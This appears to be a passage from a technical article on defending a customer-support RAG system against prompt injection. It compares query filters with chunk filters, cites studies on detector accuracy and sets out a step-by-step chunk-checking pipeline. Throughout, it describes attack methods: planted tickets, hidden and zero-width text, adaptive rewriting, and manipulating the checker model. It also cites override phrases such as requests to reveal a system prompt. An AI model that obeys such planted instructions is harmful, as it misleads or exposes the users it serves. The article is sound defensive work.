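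Missing records probably explain part of the gap too. A company can't report an attack it never notices, and both EchoLeak and the attack on Rovo could leave the user with a normal-looking answer. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products. If a customer's ticket misled the router maker's assistant, the company might delete the ticket and fix its settings without telling anyone outside.

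Even a recorded attack may end up in another category. Ravia writes that EchoLeak fits three of the risks on OWASP's list, although indirect prompt injection describes it best. Someone who classifies the incident by its result could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure, which came second in the new ranking.

Practitioners may also overestimate the danger. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models, and a striking demonstration can make an attack seem more common than it is. But the voters did not exaggerate every risk. They ranked misinformation, which includes a model's own mistakes, near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident records.

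The low count is therefore weak evidence that a help desk is safe. It still suggests that a company shouldn't assume someone is already attacking its corpus, and that ordinary wrong answers also deserve attention. The vote and the records matched more closely on excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. That risk rose from sixth place to third. In the Supabase case, the planted ticket could expose the tokens only because the assistant had permission to read them and to write its findings back into the ticket.

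## What does a query filter see, and what does a chunk filter see?

The help desk can check text at two points. Query-level filtering inspects the customer's question before the system retrieves anything. Chunk-level validation inspects each chunk and its source before allowing the chunk into the prompt. A company can run the same detection software at both points, but the system can respond to a match differently at each.

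| | Query filter | Chunk filter |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text it reads | The customer using the chat | Whoever wrote the ticket, forum page or manual |
| When it runs | Before retrieval or generation | Before the chunk enters the prompt |
| Items per request | 1 query | k chunks (5 at the help desk) |
| Ordinary text | Short questions and requests to the assistant | Complaints, repair steps, staff replies, forum posts |
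| Response to a match | Refuse the request or remove part of it | Drop or edit one chunk and answer from the rest |
| Who pays for a false alarm | A customer who gets a refusal | A customer whose answer lacks a useful passage |
| Who pays for a miss | Mainly the company, because the attacker is in their own session | Every customer whose query retrieves the chunk |

Five chunks is a realistic number because it is the default maximum in Amazon's hosted RAG service, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*.

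Software companies already offer both controls. Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one setting for attacks by the user and another for commands that a third party has hidden in documents or emails. Each setting can block the text or only record the match. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a guide to the company's NeMo Guardrails library, calls the two controls input rails and retrieval rails. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a retrieval rail can reject a chunk or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data.

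Developers seem to use chunk filters less than query filters. According to NVIDIA, the most common guardrails are input rails, which check the query, and output rails, which check the model's answer. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* warns that Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications, applies its guardrails only to the input and the generated response. A developer using Bedrock's guardrails still has to arrange a separate check for the retrieved chunks.

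### An innocent question and a hostile one

A customer asks how to get a refund for a router that failed under warranty. The query filter checks those 15 words and correctly lets them through, since the question is an ordinary one. The system then retrieves the planted ticket and four harmless chunks, about 1,500 words in all, which the query filter never checks. If a chunk filter catches the ticket, the system can drop it and answer from the other four chunks, or replace it with the sixth-ranked chunk. Otherwise, the instruction in the ticket reaches the model.

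A more accurate query filter would not change this. Suppose the nightly job adds the planted ticket to the corpus on Monday night. One customer asks the refund question earlier that day, and another asks it in the same words on Tuesday. The filter receives identical text both times, so it could protect Tuesday's customer only by refusing Monday's as well.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router and also tells the assistant to reveal its system prompt. The retriever returns five clean chunks from the manuals. The chunk filter correctly passes all five, and the instruction reaches the model inside the query. A stricter chunk filter wouldn't help, because removing chunks doesn't remove the instruction from the query. A query filter could have refused the request before the system retrieved anything.

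The query filter therefore limits what a user can make the assistant do, while the chunk filter limits how other people's text can affect that user. A public chatbot that searches a closed set of manuals mainly needs a query filter. An internal tool that ten support agents use to search customers' tickets faces little risk from its users but needs a chunk filter. The router maker lets the public write both queries and tickets, so its help desk needs both filters.

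This division is less clear when a user pastes text into the chat. A customer might paste in a suspicious email and ask whether it really came from the router maker. The query then contains a stranger's text, even though the customer means no harm. Microsoft allows for this by scanning user input for both kinds of attack.

### What query filters still do well

A query filter's main job is to catch direct injection. Microsoft lists four kinds of attack that its user shield checks for: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns inside a single message, role-play that gives the model a new persona, and encoded text. A chunk filter would not see any of these if the user typed them into the chat.

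Query filters also handle problems unrelated to injection. NVIDIA lists content safety, topic control and the masking of personal information among the uses of input rails. The help desk could refuse a request for malware or mask a card number that a customer types by mistake. It would need these checks even if nobody outside the company could add to the corpus.

Detectors catch some types of direct attack better than others. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three freely available detectors, one from the security company Protect AI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of 396 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but between 53% and 84% of 263 direct injections from the same collection as the harmless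 prompts.

At the same settings, the detectors also flagged between 13% and 46% of 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, I found the serial number" might get a refusal, but would at least know that something went wrong and could rephrase.

A third use is to detect people probing the assistant for weaknesses. An attacker in the chat can keep rewording a request until one version works, and all of those attempts belong to one session. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, by Ahmed and colleagues, proposes an alert for when a single session triggers the filters too often within a few turns. It also proposes one for when the share of sessions that trigger a filter rises well above normal, which could indicate an automated campaign. These alerts can work even when the filter misses some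 of the attempts.

### A normal query can be an abnormal chunk

Query filters and chunk filters must both separate harmless instructions from hostile ones, but the harmless instructions differ. "Translate this into French" is an ordinary request from a user, but it would be strange in a retrieved refund ticket, where it could plausibly be meant only for the AI. Chunks can also contain ordinary instructions, such as "hold the reset button for ten seconds" in a manual.

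Biswas moved three detectors from prompts to documents without changing their settings. The documents were emails and tables, some with an extra instruction at the end. One group of instructions told the model to change its output, for example by translating it, encoding it or replacing words with emoji. The detectors missed between 69% and 97% of these. They also wrongly flagged between 3% and 40% of the 778 harmless documents, compared with 1% of harmless original prompts at the same thresholds.

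Another experiment by Biswas suggests one reason for the misses. Protect AI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions of this kind an average attack score of 0.52 out of 1 on their own, but only 0.07 inside a document. Padding of the same length did not have this effect, so the ordinary text around the instruction seems to have made it look safe. A few hundred words about a dead router could also make the sentence in the planted ticket look safe.

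False alarms depend just as much on the kind of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the same Protect AI model, at its default setting, on several kinds of harmless material:

- 0.5% of web pages
- 1.2% of business emails
- 9.8% of passages from README files, which explain how to install and use software
- 66.9% of records from a simulated customer-service system for a retailer and an airline

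These are the shares the model wrongly flagged. The README passages that caused trouble for a similar detector were full of tables, badges and links, and contained few instructions. Removing this formatting cut the Protect AI model's false alarms on README files from 9.8% to 4.2%. The help desk's corpus mixes web pages, correspondence and technical documentation, so the company would have to test any detector on a sample of its own harmless chunks first, rather than rely on a single published error rate.

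### False alarms add up across five chunks

A query filter makes one decision per request, while the help desk's chunk filter makes five. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of k harmless chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a chunk filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless chunks and each query retrieves five, the chance that a query loses at least one harmless chunk is 4.9%, assuming the errors are independent. On a day with 1,000 harmless queries, a query filter with the same error rate would wrongly stop about 10. The chunk filter would remove about 50 harmless chunks, and about 49 queries would lose at least one.

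Liu measured the same effect in AI agents, which may read several tool outputs before they finish a task. The test used 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for agents. The Protect AI model flagged 30.1% of the outputs, and 69.1% of the tasks included at least one flagged output. The formula predicts about 71% at the average of 3.5 outputs per task. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the outputs, so choosing a detector carefully can avoid much of this problem.

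Liu counts a task as lost whenever the detector flags one of its outputs. This makes sense for an agent that can't pay a bill without reading it, but a RAG system can often answer without the flagged chunk. If the help desk's filter drops one of five chunks about warranty refunds, the other four may contain the same information. The loss is more serious when the dropped chunk is an old ticket with the only recorded fix for a rare fault.

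That customer gets a poor answer and no sign that anything is missing. The mistake will probably recur, since a filter that flags the ticket once will usually flag it again. There may be no complaints, because customers don't know the fix exists. A log of dropped chunks would let a staff member find the error, and a single correction would restore the ticket for everyone. Microsoft also suggests that developers who see false alarms consider exempting trusted sources from document scanning, which would suit the manuals better than the forum pages.

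### The same classifier in both positions

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, applied the same classifier first to the user's query and then to the retrieved documents. The test system was an AI agent whose memory persisted between sessions. Its corpus contained a planted memo, written like a compliance rule, that told the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. The agent saved this rule in one session and could act on it in a later one.

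Leong ran each set-up 360 times, 40 times with each of nine openly available models. The attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs without a defence, and in 88.9% whether the classifier checked the query or the documents. The small difference came from a single run that timed out.

The two filters failed for different reasons. The query filter found nothing because the query was harmless and the memo was not in it. The document filter examined the memo in every run but never removed it. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the memo's formal legal language didn't resemble them.

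In a follow-up, Leong showed the memo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model flagged it all 50 times and raised no false alarms on 50 presentations of harmless compliance documents. This shows that a better detector can fix the document filter's failure. The query filter would have failed with any detector, because the planted text never reached it. The follow-up tested only one attack, and the models judged the documents outside the agent, so the result doesn't show how they would perform in a running system.

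### One chatbot with filters at three points

Ahmed and colleagues tested an input filter, a chunk filter and output checks in the same customer-support chatbot. For each query, the chatbot retrieved three chunks from 500 documents of public product documentation and frequently asked questions. They ran the chatbot with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and averaged the results.

The input filter combined a list of known attack patterns with a trained classifier. The second layer scanned each retrieved chunk for a shorter list of patterns and dropped or labelled any chunk that matched. It also tagged each part of the prompt with its source and told the model which sources outranked others. The third layer checked the finished answer for signs of a successful attack, such as text copied from the system prompt.

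The ranking of sources puts retrieved text above the user, which is questionable for a corpus with outside text because a stranger's ticket would outrank the customer's question. OpenAI's message format for its gpt-oss models instead gives search results the least authority.

The test set contained 284 attacks, 184 of them direct and 100 in documents. Ahmed and colleagues also used harmless queries to count how often the system wrongly blocked or altered one.

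| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Chunk scan and source tags | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input filter, chunk scan and source tags | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input filter and output checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Chunk scan, source tags and output checks | 22.4% | 7.4% |
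| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Fewer attacks succeeded with the input filter (44.2%) than with the chunk scan and source tags (51.8%), but the filter could work only on direct attacks, which made up 65% of the total. It reduced the number of successful attacks by about 77, all of them direct. If direct and indirect attacks were equally successful without the filter, it would have cut the success rate of direct attacks from 71% to about 29% and left the rate for indirect attacks at 71%.

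If the proportions had been reversed, with 184 of the 284 attacks in documents, the input filter would have averaged about 57%. The chunk scan and source tags would then have ranked above it, provided they worked at least as well on indirect attacks as on direct ones. The ranking in the table therefore reflects the mix of attacks in the test set more than it reflects which filter a help desk needs.

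The text of the study gives no separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks, but the combined results limit how many indirect attacks the chunk scan and source tags could have stopped. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the input filter alone stopped about 77, the chunk scan and source tags alone stopped about 56, and all three together stopped about 113. That is 20 fewer than the sum of 77 and 56, so at least about 20 attacks could be stopped either by the input filter or by the chunk scan and source tags. Those attacks must have been direct, because the input filter can't stop indirect ones. The chunk scan and source tags therefore stopped at most about 36 of the 100 indirect attacks, assuming that adding a layer never helps an attack succeed.

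A stronger chunk filter might have done better. Ahmed and colleagues gave the chunk scanner no trained classifier, and its short list covered only commands to override the system's instructions and attempts to change the model's role. They did not test the scanner separately from the source tags, so we can't tell how many of the 36 to credit to each. The false-alarm figures don't help to judge the scanner because they count harmless queries, not harmless chunks.

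The study supports using several layers. If the layers had worked independently, all three together would have left an attack success rate of about 17%. The measured rate was 11.3%, which suggests that the layers tended to catch different attacks. The combined reduction was 60.1 percentage points, while the separate reductions add up to 79.6, so Ahmed and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones.

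Thirty-two attacks got past all three layers. Twelve used new wording that the input filter missed. Eight were implicit instructions in retrieved text, such as a remark at the end of an FAQ entry that suggests a different style of answer, and they contained none of the explicit commands on the chunk scanner's list. Another seven changed the chatbot's behaviour too little for the output checks to detect. The last five reportedly spread an attack over several messages, even though the experiment sent every attack as a single message.

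Other numbers are inconsistent. The attack sources add up to 2,240 examples (612 from public benchmarks, 188 written by hand and 1,440 paraphrases), but the table of the full dataset lists 2,840. The complete system's false-alarm rate is also too low. The input filter alone blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless queries, and adding checks can't lower that rate, yet the rate with all three layers was 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer injections reaching the output checks, but harmless queries contain no injections.

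The paraphrases may also have inflated the input filter's results. GPT-4o reworded each original attack twice, and the researchers used 80% of the dataset for training. If one version of an attack was in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier was tested on text very similar to its training data.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B are also old models by now, so the 71.4% success rate without a defence may not apply to a help desk that uses a current model. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the simulated attacker knew nothing about the filters. A real attacker who learned which phrases the chunk scanner looked for could write a ticket without them.

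## How is a retrieved chunk checked, step by step?

The chunk scanner in Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot used only a short list of phrases. A fuller check also establishes where a chunk came from, cleans its text and applies stronger detectors before deciding what to do with the chunk. Tests that need the least computation run first. Cleaning comes before detection because a detector can't match a phrase that an attacker has broken up with invisible characters.

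| Step | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source and permissions | Metadata | Look up who wrote the chunk, how it arrived and who may read it | Trust label, or refusal | Missing or wrong metadata |
| 2. Characters | Raw text | Remove invisible characters, standardise variants, decode encoded strings | Readable text, plus a decoded copy | Damage to code and numbers |
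| 3. Hidden text | Original page or file | Remove or mark what a human reader would not see | Visible text, plus a list of what was hidden | Commands in plain view remain |
| 4. Known patterns | Cleaned text | Search for phrases and markers typical of attacks | Matches and their positions | New wording |
| 5. Classifier | Cleaned text | Compare an attack score with a threshold | Scores | Misses in long text, false alarms in short text |
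| 6. Language model | Cleaned text and a fixed question | Ask whether any sentence tries to instruct the assistant | Sentence numbers | The chunk manipulates the checker |
| 7. Decision | All earlier results | Apply fixed rules | One of five decisions | Too much weight on one detector |

Some steps can run when the system indexes a chunk and others only when a query retrieves it, but the order stays the same.

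### Source and permissions

The software first reads the chunk's metadata, the record stored with the text. For the planted ticket, this should show that a customer sent it through a web form. The software ignores any statement in the text about its own origin. If the record lists no source, the software treats the chunk as outside text.

The software also checks whether this user may read the chunk. Okta, which sells access-control software, points out in its guide *How to Secure RAG Workflows* that permission to open a folder doesn't imply permission to read every document in it. Some systems therefore need permissions on individual documents or even chunks. At the help desk, an old ticket may contain a home address that other customers must not see.

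According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's 2026 guidance advises developers to apply access checks before retrieval. If the help desk applied them only after retrieval, forbidden chunks could take several of the five places and leave the model with too little text to answer from.

### Invisible characters and hidden text

An attacker can put zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, between the letters of a word. A reader sees the ordinary word, but a search for it fails. Replacing Latin letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet has the same effect.

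Normalisation removes the invisible characters and converts variants to a standard form. The usual method, a Unicode standard called NFKC, turns 10⁵ into 105, which could corrupt a technical manual. It also doesn't change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so the software needs a separate list of look-alikes. The help desk can protect its manuals by removing invisible characters everywhere but making the other changes only in a copy for the detectors.

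That copy should also include decoded text. If a ticket contains a string in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, the detectors can then check the decoded version. The decoded version should stay out of the prompt, because adding it could turn an unreadable command into a readable one.

The software looks for hidden text in the original page and can either delete it or mark it as hidden. Marking is safer for image descriptions, which sighted readers don't see, because they may contain the only label for a wiring diagram.

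*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested both kinds of cleaning on 6,200 social-media-style pages. The planted instructions used five carriers: hidden page elements, off-screen text, image descriptions, screen-reader labels, and zero-width characters. The prompt included an instruction not to follow instructions in retrieved text, but attacks succeeded for an average of 24.9% of queries.

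Sanitising the HTML, which removes hidden elements and risky attributes, lowered the average attack success rate to 13.1%. Normalising characters lowered it only to 21.3%, because the two methods worked on different carriers. Sanitising cut the success rate for hidden elements from 34.0% to 12.3% but barely changed the rate for zero-width attacks, which went from 23.2% to 23.0%. Normalising cut the zero-width rate to 7.8% but left the rate for hidden elements at 33.1%. Neither method did much to stop attacks that used screen-reader labels.

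When Guo and Wei combined the two methods with a rule that the model must cite a passage for every sentence, the average fell to 4.7%. Sanitising added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about a second, and normalising added 5. Cleaning also reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

Of the attacks that survived, 49% were commands in visible body text, which sanitising deliberately preserves. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside code, where normalisation can miss them. Router tickets often include pasted configuration files, so the help desk would need to test that case. The answering models are old, but both kinds of cleaning are needed whatever the model.

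### Patterns and classifiers

A pattern list can cover more than well-known phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a cleaner for AI agents that uses only rules, without calling a model. It removes forged role markers and text that addresses the agent about its task. It also replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account. A similar rule for refund addresses would suit the help desk and could work even on a false claim that contains no instruction.

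Lists of attack phrases miss attacks that use other words. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested detectors on legal contracts, which are full of legitimate commands. Before scoring any contracts, the researchers wrote five patterns from published attack phrases. The patterns flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary contracts but matched only two of the nine planted instructions. Still, none of the eleven openly available classifiers in the test beat them on both measures.

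Surrounding text causes many of the classifiers' misses, as Biswas also found. The first version of Protect AI's detector flagged three of four plainly worded attacks on their own. When Heimann and colleagues inserted those three into contracts, it flagged only 2% of the resulting documents.

Scoring one sentence at a time avoids this problem but can flag more harmless text. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged ordinary contract text 37 percentage points more often in 64-token passages than in 96-token passages. A help desk could score both the whole chunk and each sentence, with separate thresholds for chunks and sentences.

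### What to ask the language model

A language model can take a sentence's purpose into account, which pattern matching can't. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a set of guardrails for AI agents, prompts a model to classify whether retrieved content works as a "live instruction" to the assistant or its tools, or is ordinary source material or quoted text. That distinction would help with a ticket in which a customer quotes a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine.

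Heimann and colleagues used a two-part test of an instruction's target and effect, and counted a passage as manipulation only if it met both parts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 always scored a contract higher when it contained a planted instruction, and flagged no ordinary contracts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as good at finding attacks but flagged 1.7% to 5% of ordinary contracts. It also flagged about 80% of contracts containing a harmless request for AI systems to mention the contract's date.

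They then had Haiku read every passage and sent only the ones it flagged to Opus. On one of their two collections, this combination caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout.

The check should test whether following a sentence in the chunk would change what the assistant does for this user. It shouldn't depend on whether the text mentions AI, because the EchoLeak email never did.

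### The checker reads the hostile text too

The checking model is also a language model, so a chunk can contain instructions for it. An attacker might include a note that the text has already passed a security review. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models that evaluate other text, describes attacks that optimise wording to manipulate the verdict. Other attacks insert emoji or other characters into words, which splits them into unusual tokens and makes harmful content harder for the model to recognise.

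The results on contracts don't measure the risk of planted text written to get past the checker, because Heimann and colleagues wrote theirs to mislead a contract reviewer.

If an attacker plants text in a chunk that makes the checker approve it, the system is no worse off than with no check. But if the checker can send email or read customer records, the attacker could use the planted text to exploit that access. The checker should therefore have no tools and no private data beyond the chunk.

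The checker's reply should also be as limited as possible. If the model returns only sentence numbers, ordinary code can do the cutting, and an attacker can't use the checker to write new text into the prompt. The code should reject a reply in any other form and hold the chunk, because an attacker could cause a malformed reply on purpose. Any explanation from the checker can go into the log, but another model shouldn't treat it as trustworthy.

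A second safeguard is to keep the model's verdict from overriding the other checks. If a pattern matches text in a stranger's ticket but the model's check flags nothing, a person can review the ticket.

### Five possible decisions

**Admit** suits a manual chunk that raised no alarm, or one that the language model has cleared.

**Admit with a warning label** suits most tickets and forum posts. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested spotlighting, which puts special delimiters around retrieved text, on 122 real professional documents with planted text that imitated their style. Attacks succeeded in 31 cases without a defence and in 23 with the delimiters, and the model did its proper task about equally well either way. Labels are therefore worth having, but most of the risk remains.

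**Cutting out the offending span** works when a chunk is useful and the software can locate the planted passage. If the planted sentence in the router ticket is 25 words long, cutting it keeps the other 275 of the chunk's 300 words, including the fault and the staff member's fix, which the software would lose if it dropped the whole chunk.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, compared two ways of removing planted instructions. The first classified each sentence and deleted those it flagged, which removed the instruction in 80% to 100% of cases. The second used a model trained to copy out the instruction, then deleted the matching passage. This worked very well when the instruction was at the end of a document, but in some tests it removed only 42% of instructions in the middle, where the planted sentence appears in the router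 ticket.

The detector wrongly flagged about 12% of clean documents, but deleting sentences from them changed the accuracy of three models on questions about the documents by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Dropping the flagged documents would have removed every answer they contained.

A cut can still remove too much or too little. *SPILLWAY* leaves an inert placeholder where it removes text, but when a clause addresses the agent, it removes everything from that clause to the end of the returned text. In the router ticket, that could delete the staff reply. A cut can also miss part of an instruction that the attacker has spread over several sentences. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) proposes following the connections from a suspicious sentence to its neighbours to remove the whole passage.

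**Dropping the chunk** is the right choice when the user is not allowed to read it, when the cut would leave little text, or when what remains still looks hostile.

**Hold for human review** suits cases where the detectors disagree or a company manual seems to contain an attack. A held chunk stays out of prompts until someone reads it, so the customer doesn't have to wait. Heimann and colleagues prefer alerting a person to blocking a document automatically, but warn that too many false alarms make people stop paying attention. If the help desk held 2% of its 6,000 outside chunks, staff would have 120 to read.

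The whole chunk can also be rewritten. In Pai's test, a plain paraphrase stopped almost no attacks and often lost the numbers that the task needed. Pai's own system scores each sentence, rewrites the suspicious ones and checks that the facts survive. It reduced successful attacks from 31 to 19, but with so few cases, this result and the one for delimiters could both be partly luck. Pai acknowledges that the system could also mistake a planted instruction for a fact and then check that it survives the rewrite.

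### Two chunks through the check

In the pseudocode below, `text` is what the answering model would read, and `extra` holds the normalised copy, decoded strings and hidden words, which only the detectors read.

```
check(chunk, user):
    if user may not read chunk:   return DROP         # step 1
    curated = source is on the company's curated list

    text, extra = clean(chunk.original)               # steps 2, 3
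    hit   = pattern_match(text, extra)                # step 4
    score = classifier(text, extra)                   # step 5
    if curated and not hit and score < 0.5:
        return ADMIT(text)

    spans = ask_model(text, extra)                    # step 6
    if the reply is invalid:      return HOLD

    if spans is empty:                                # step 7
        if curated:               return ADMIT(text)
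        if hit:                   return HOLD
        return ADMIT_WITH_LABEL(text)
    if curated:                   return HOLD
    rest = cut(text, spans)
    if rest is too short or ask_model(rest) finds more:
        return DROP
    return ADMIT_WITH_LABEL(rest)
```

The planted ticket came through a web form, so it isn't curated. We assume the company allows customers to read it. Cleaning doesn't change the ticket, because it contains nothing hidden. A pattern matches the sentence that addresses AI assistants. The classifier might score the ticket at only 0.31, because the text around that sentence is an ordinary complaint. The language model returns the number of the planted sentence, the code removes that sentence, and a second check finds nothing else. The remaining 275 words enter the prompt labelled "customer message, unverified". If the model had missed the sentence, the pattern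 match would have sent the ticket to a person.

The harmless chunk is a curated manual page on replacing a router's settings, which includes the instruction "delete the old configuration first". Suppose a broad pattern for deletion commands matches the page and the classifier gives it a score of 0.62. Neither result removes it. The language model labels the sentence as an instruction to a customer on preparing the router, not an instruction to the assistant, so the page enters the prompt unchanged.

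A forum post with the same advice would match the pattern and go to human review, so a pattern that often matches ordinary repair steps is too broad for this list.

In this version, the classifier matters only for the manuals, because every ticket and forum chunk goes to the language model anyway. Sending them all is affordable for a small corpus. Pai's system makes up to five model calls per document and costs about $0.01 per document, so checking all 6,000 outside chunks once at that price would cost about $60. A company that sent only flagged chunks to the model would save money but miss every attack that neither the patterns nor the classifier flagged.

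### What to log

Schneider describes teams that learn of a bad answer from a complaint and then find that their log contains the question and the answer but not the chunks between them. For each answer, the help desk should record:

- the query, the answer and the time
- the ID, version, source, rank and similarity score of every retrieved chunk
- the result of each step, with the version of the pattern list, classifier and checking model
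- the decision, any text that the software cut, and the exact text that entered the prompt
- any later correction by a staff member

Suppose a customer complains about being sent to a strange refund address. A staff member searches the logged answers for the address and finds that it came from a ticket in one of the five retrieved chunks. The staff member then searches for that chunk's ID to find every other answer that used the ticket. The company can remove the ticket and warn the customers who received those answers.

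The log will contain hostile text and personal information, so it needs its own access limits. If staff use an AI tool to search it, the tool may read a planted instruction, much as the coding assistant did in the Supabase attack.

With a log, the company can also try a detector before relying on it. The system in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) always runs detection, but removal can be switched off. With removal off, the company could see what the detector would have cut from a month of real chunks.

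### How well does cleaning work?

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) compared patterns, a classifier and a language model as ways of cleaning the same chunks. The paper studied models that write questions and answers about documents to train other models. The answering step resembles RAG because a model receives a request and a chunk.

They inserted an instruction in the middle of each chunk. The 17 types of instruction differed in strictness, purpose and format. Six open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters then answered requests about the chunks. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also judged whether each answer had followed the inserted instruction.

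| Cleaning method | Answers that followed the instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| Keywords and patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Protect AI classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Language model (*PromptArmor* (2025)) | 66.3% | 98.4% |

*PromptArmor* uses a language model to identify injected text, then removes the part of the chunk that most closely matches it. The paper shares its name with the company that tested Rovo.

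The simplest method did best, but many of the attacks suited it because they were direct orders to give a fixed reply. The patterns often reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero. They did worse on forged system markers and on instructions spread over several lines of an FAQ. In the contract test, patterns written in advance found only two of nine attacks. The clean text came from research papers and patient records, which contain fewer commands than a router manual, so the help desk shouldn't expect to keep 100% of its clean text.

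Cleaning with a language model probably did poorly because of the models used. The share of answers that followed the instruction after cleaning ranged from 42.5% with the largest Gemma model to 87.1% with a small Qwen model. The share of clean text kept also varied, which suggests that each model did its own checking. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on contracts, so which model does the checking may matter more than whether one is used.

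*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on the same 13 datasets, three of them built for RAG. The planted instructions promoted products, inserted phishing links, or falsely announced blocked accounts and system failures. The table gives averages with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generating the answers. "Task score" measures how well the system did its intended task when there was no attack.

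| Defence | Method | Task score | Plain instruction succeeded | Known tricks succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| *PISanitizer* (2025) | Removes suspect tokens | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspect text | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| *PromptArmor* | Removes suspect text | 74% | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the answering model to resist | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
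| DataSentinel | Detects and rejects | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | Detects and rejects | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Detects and rejects | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | Detects and rejects | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

*PISanitizer*, which Geng also helped develop, works by cutting text, and it stopped most of the fixed attacks without lowering the task score. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but mainly because it rejected harmless text too.

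The adaptive attack used another language model to rewrite the planted text in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If none worked, it revised them based on the defence's response, making the text subtler if the defence had detected it and more forceful if the model had ignored it. An attack counted as successful if any version worked.

Someone attacking the help desk could do something similar, though more slowly. They could file several differently worded tickets, wait for the nightly job, then ask about refunds in the public chat to see which one worked.

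In tests by Geng and colleagues, a better answering model helped but didn't solve the problem. On one dataset, with no added defence, plain injected instructions succeeded in 70% of cases against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer versions of both models may do better.

Geng and colleagues also planted false statements that did not need to contain instructions. The system gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases without a defence, 67% with *PISanitizer* and 82% with *PromptArmor*. The forum post with the wrong refund address is an attack of this kind. A rule about changed refund addresses might catch it. If not, the model's only warning would be the label from the source check.

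## Does a chunk filter work better when it also reads the query?

A filter that reads only the chunk doesn't have the customer's question, and some sentences are hard to judge without it. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example of an order to delete all previous output, which is normal in the manual for a disk utility but hostile in a news extract. A filter that scores the sentence by itself will score it the same both times, so it will get one of them wrong.

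Two kinds of context could help a filter judge an instruction in a chunk. The surrounding text shows whether the instruction comes from a manual or a news story, and the query shows what the user is trying to do. If a customer asks how to replace a router's settings, "delete the old configuration first" is part of the answer. The same instruction is out of place in a chunk retrieved for a refund question, though it may still be harmless.

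According to *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), most earlier methods for finding malicious sentences judged each sentence on its own. The paper proposes a classifier f(q, s) that reads the query q and the whole retrieved text s, then labels every sentence in s.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to sort retrieved text into three classes: text without instructions, text whose instructions fit the user's task, and text whose instructions conflict with it. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block this advice.

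AlignSentinel measures how strongly a language model's attention links the retrieved text to the user's request. The links tend to be weaker when the text contains a hostile instruction. The better of its two versions missed 2–3% of hostile texts and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a help desk that rents its model would have to run a second, open model for the check.

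### How much does the query add?

Rai tested the idea directly on RAG, with a detector of about 0.5 billion parameters that can run on a company's own hardware. The detector reads a query and a retrieved text, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

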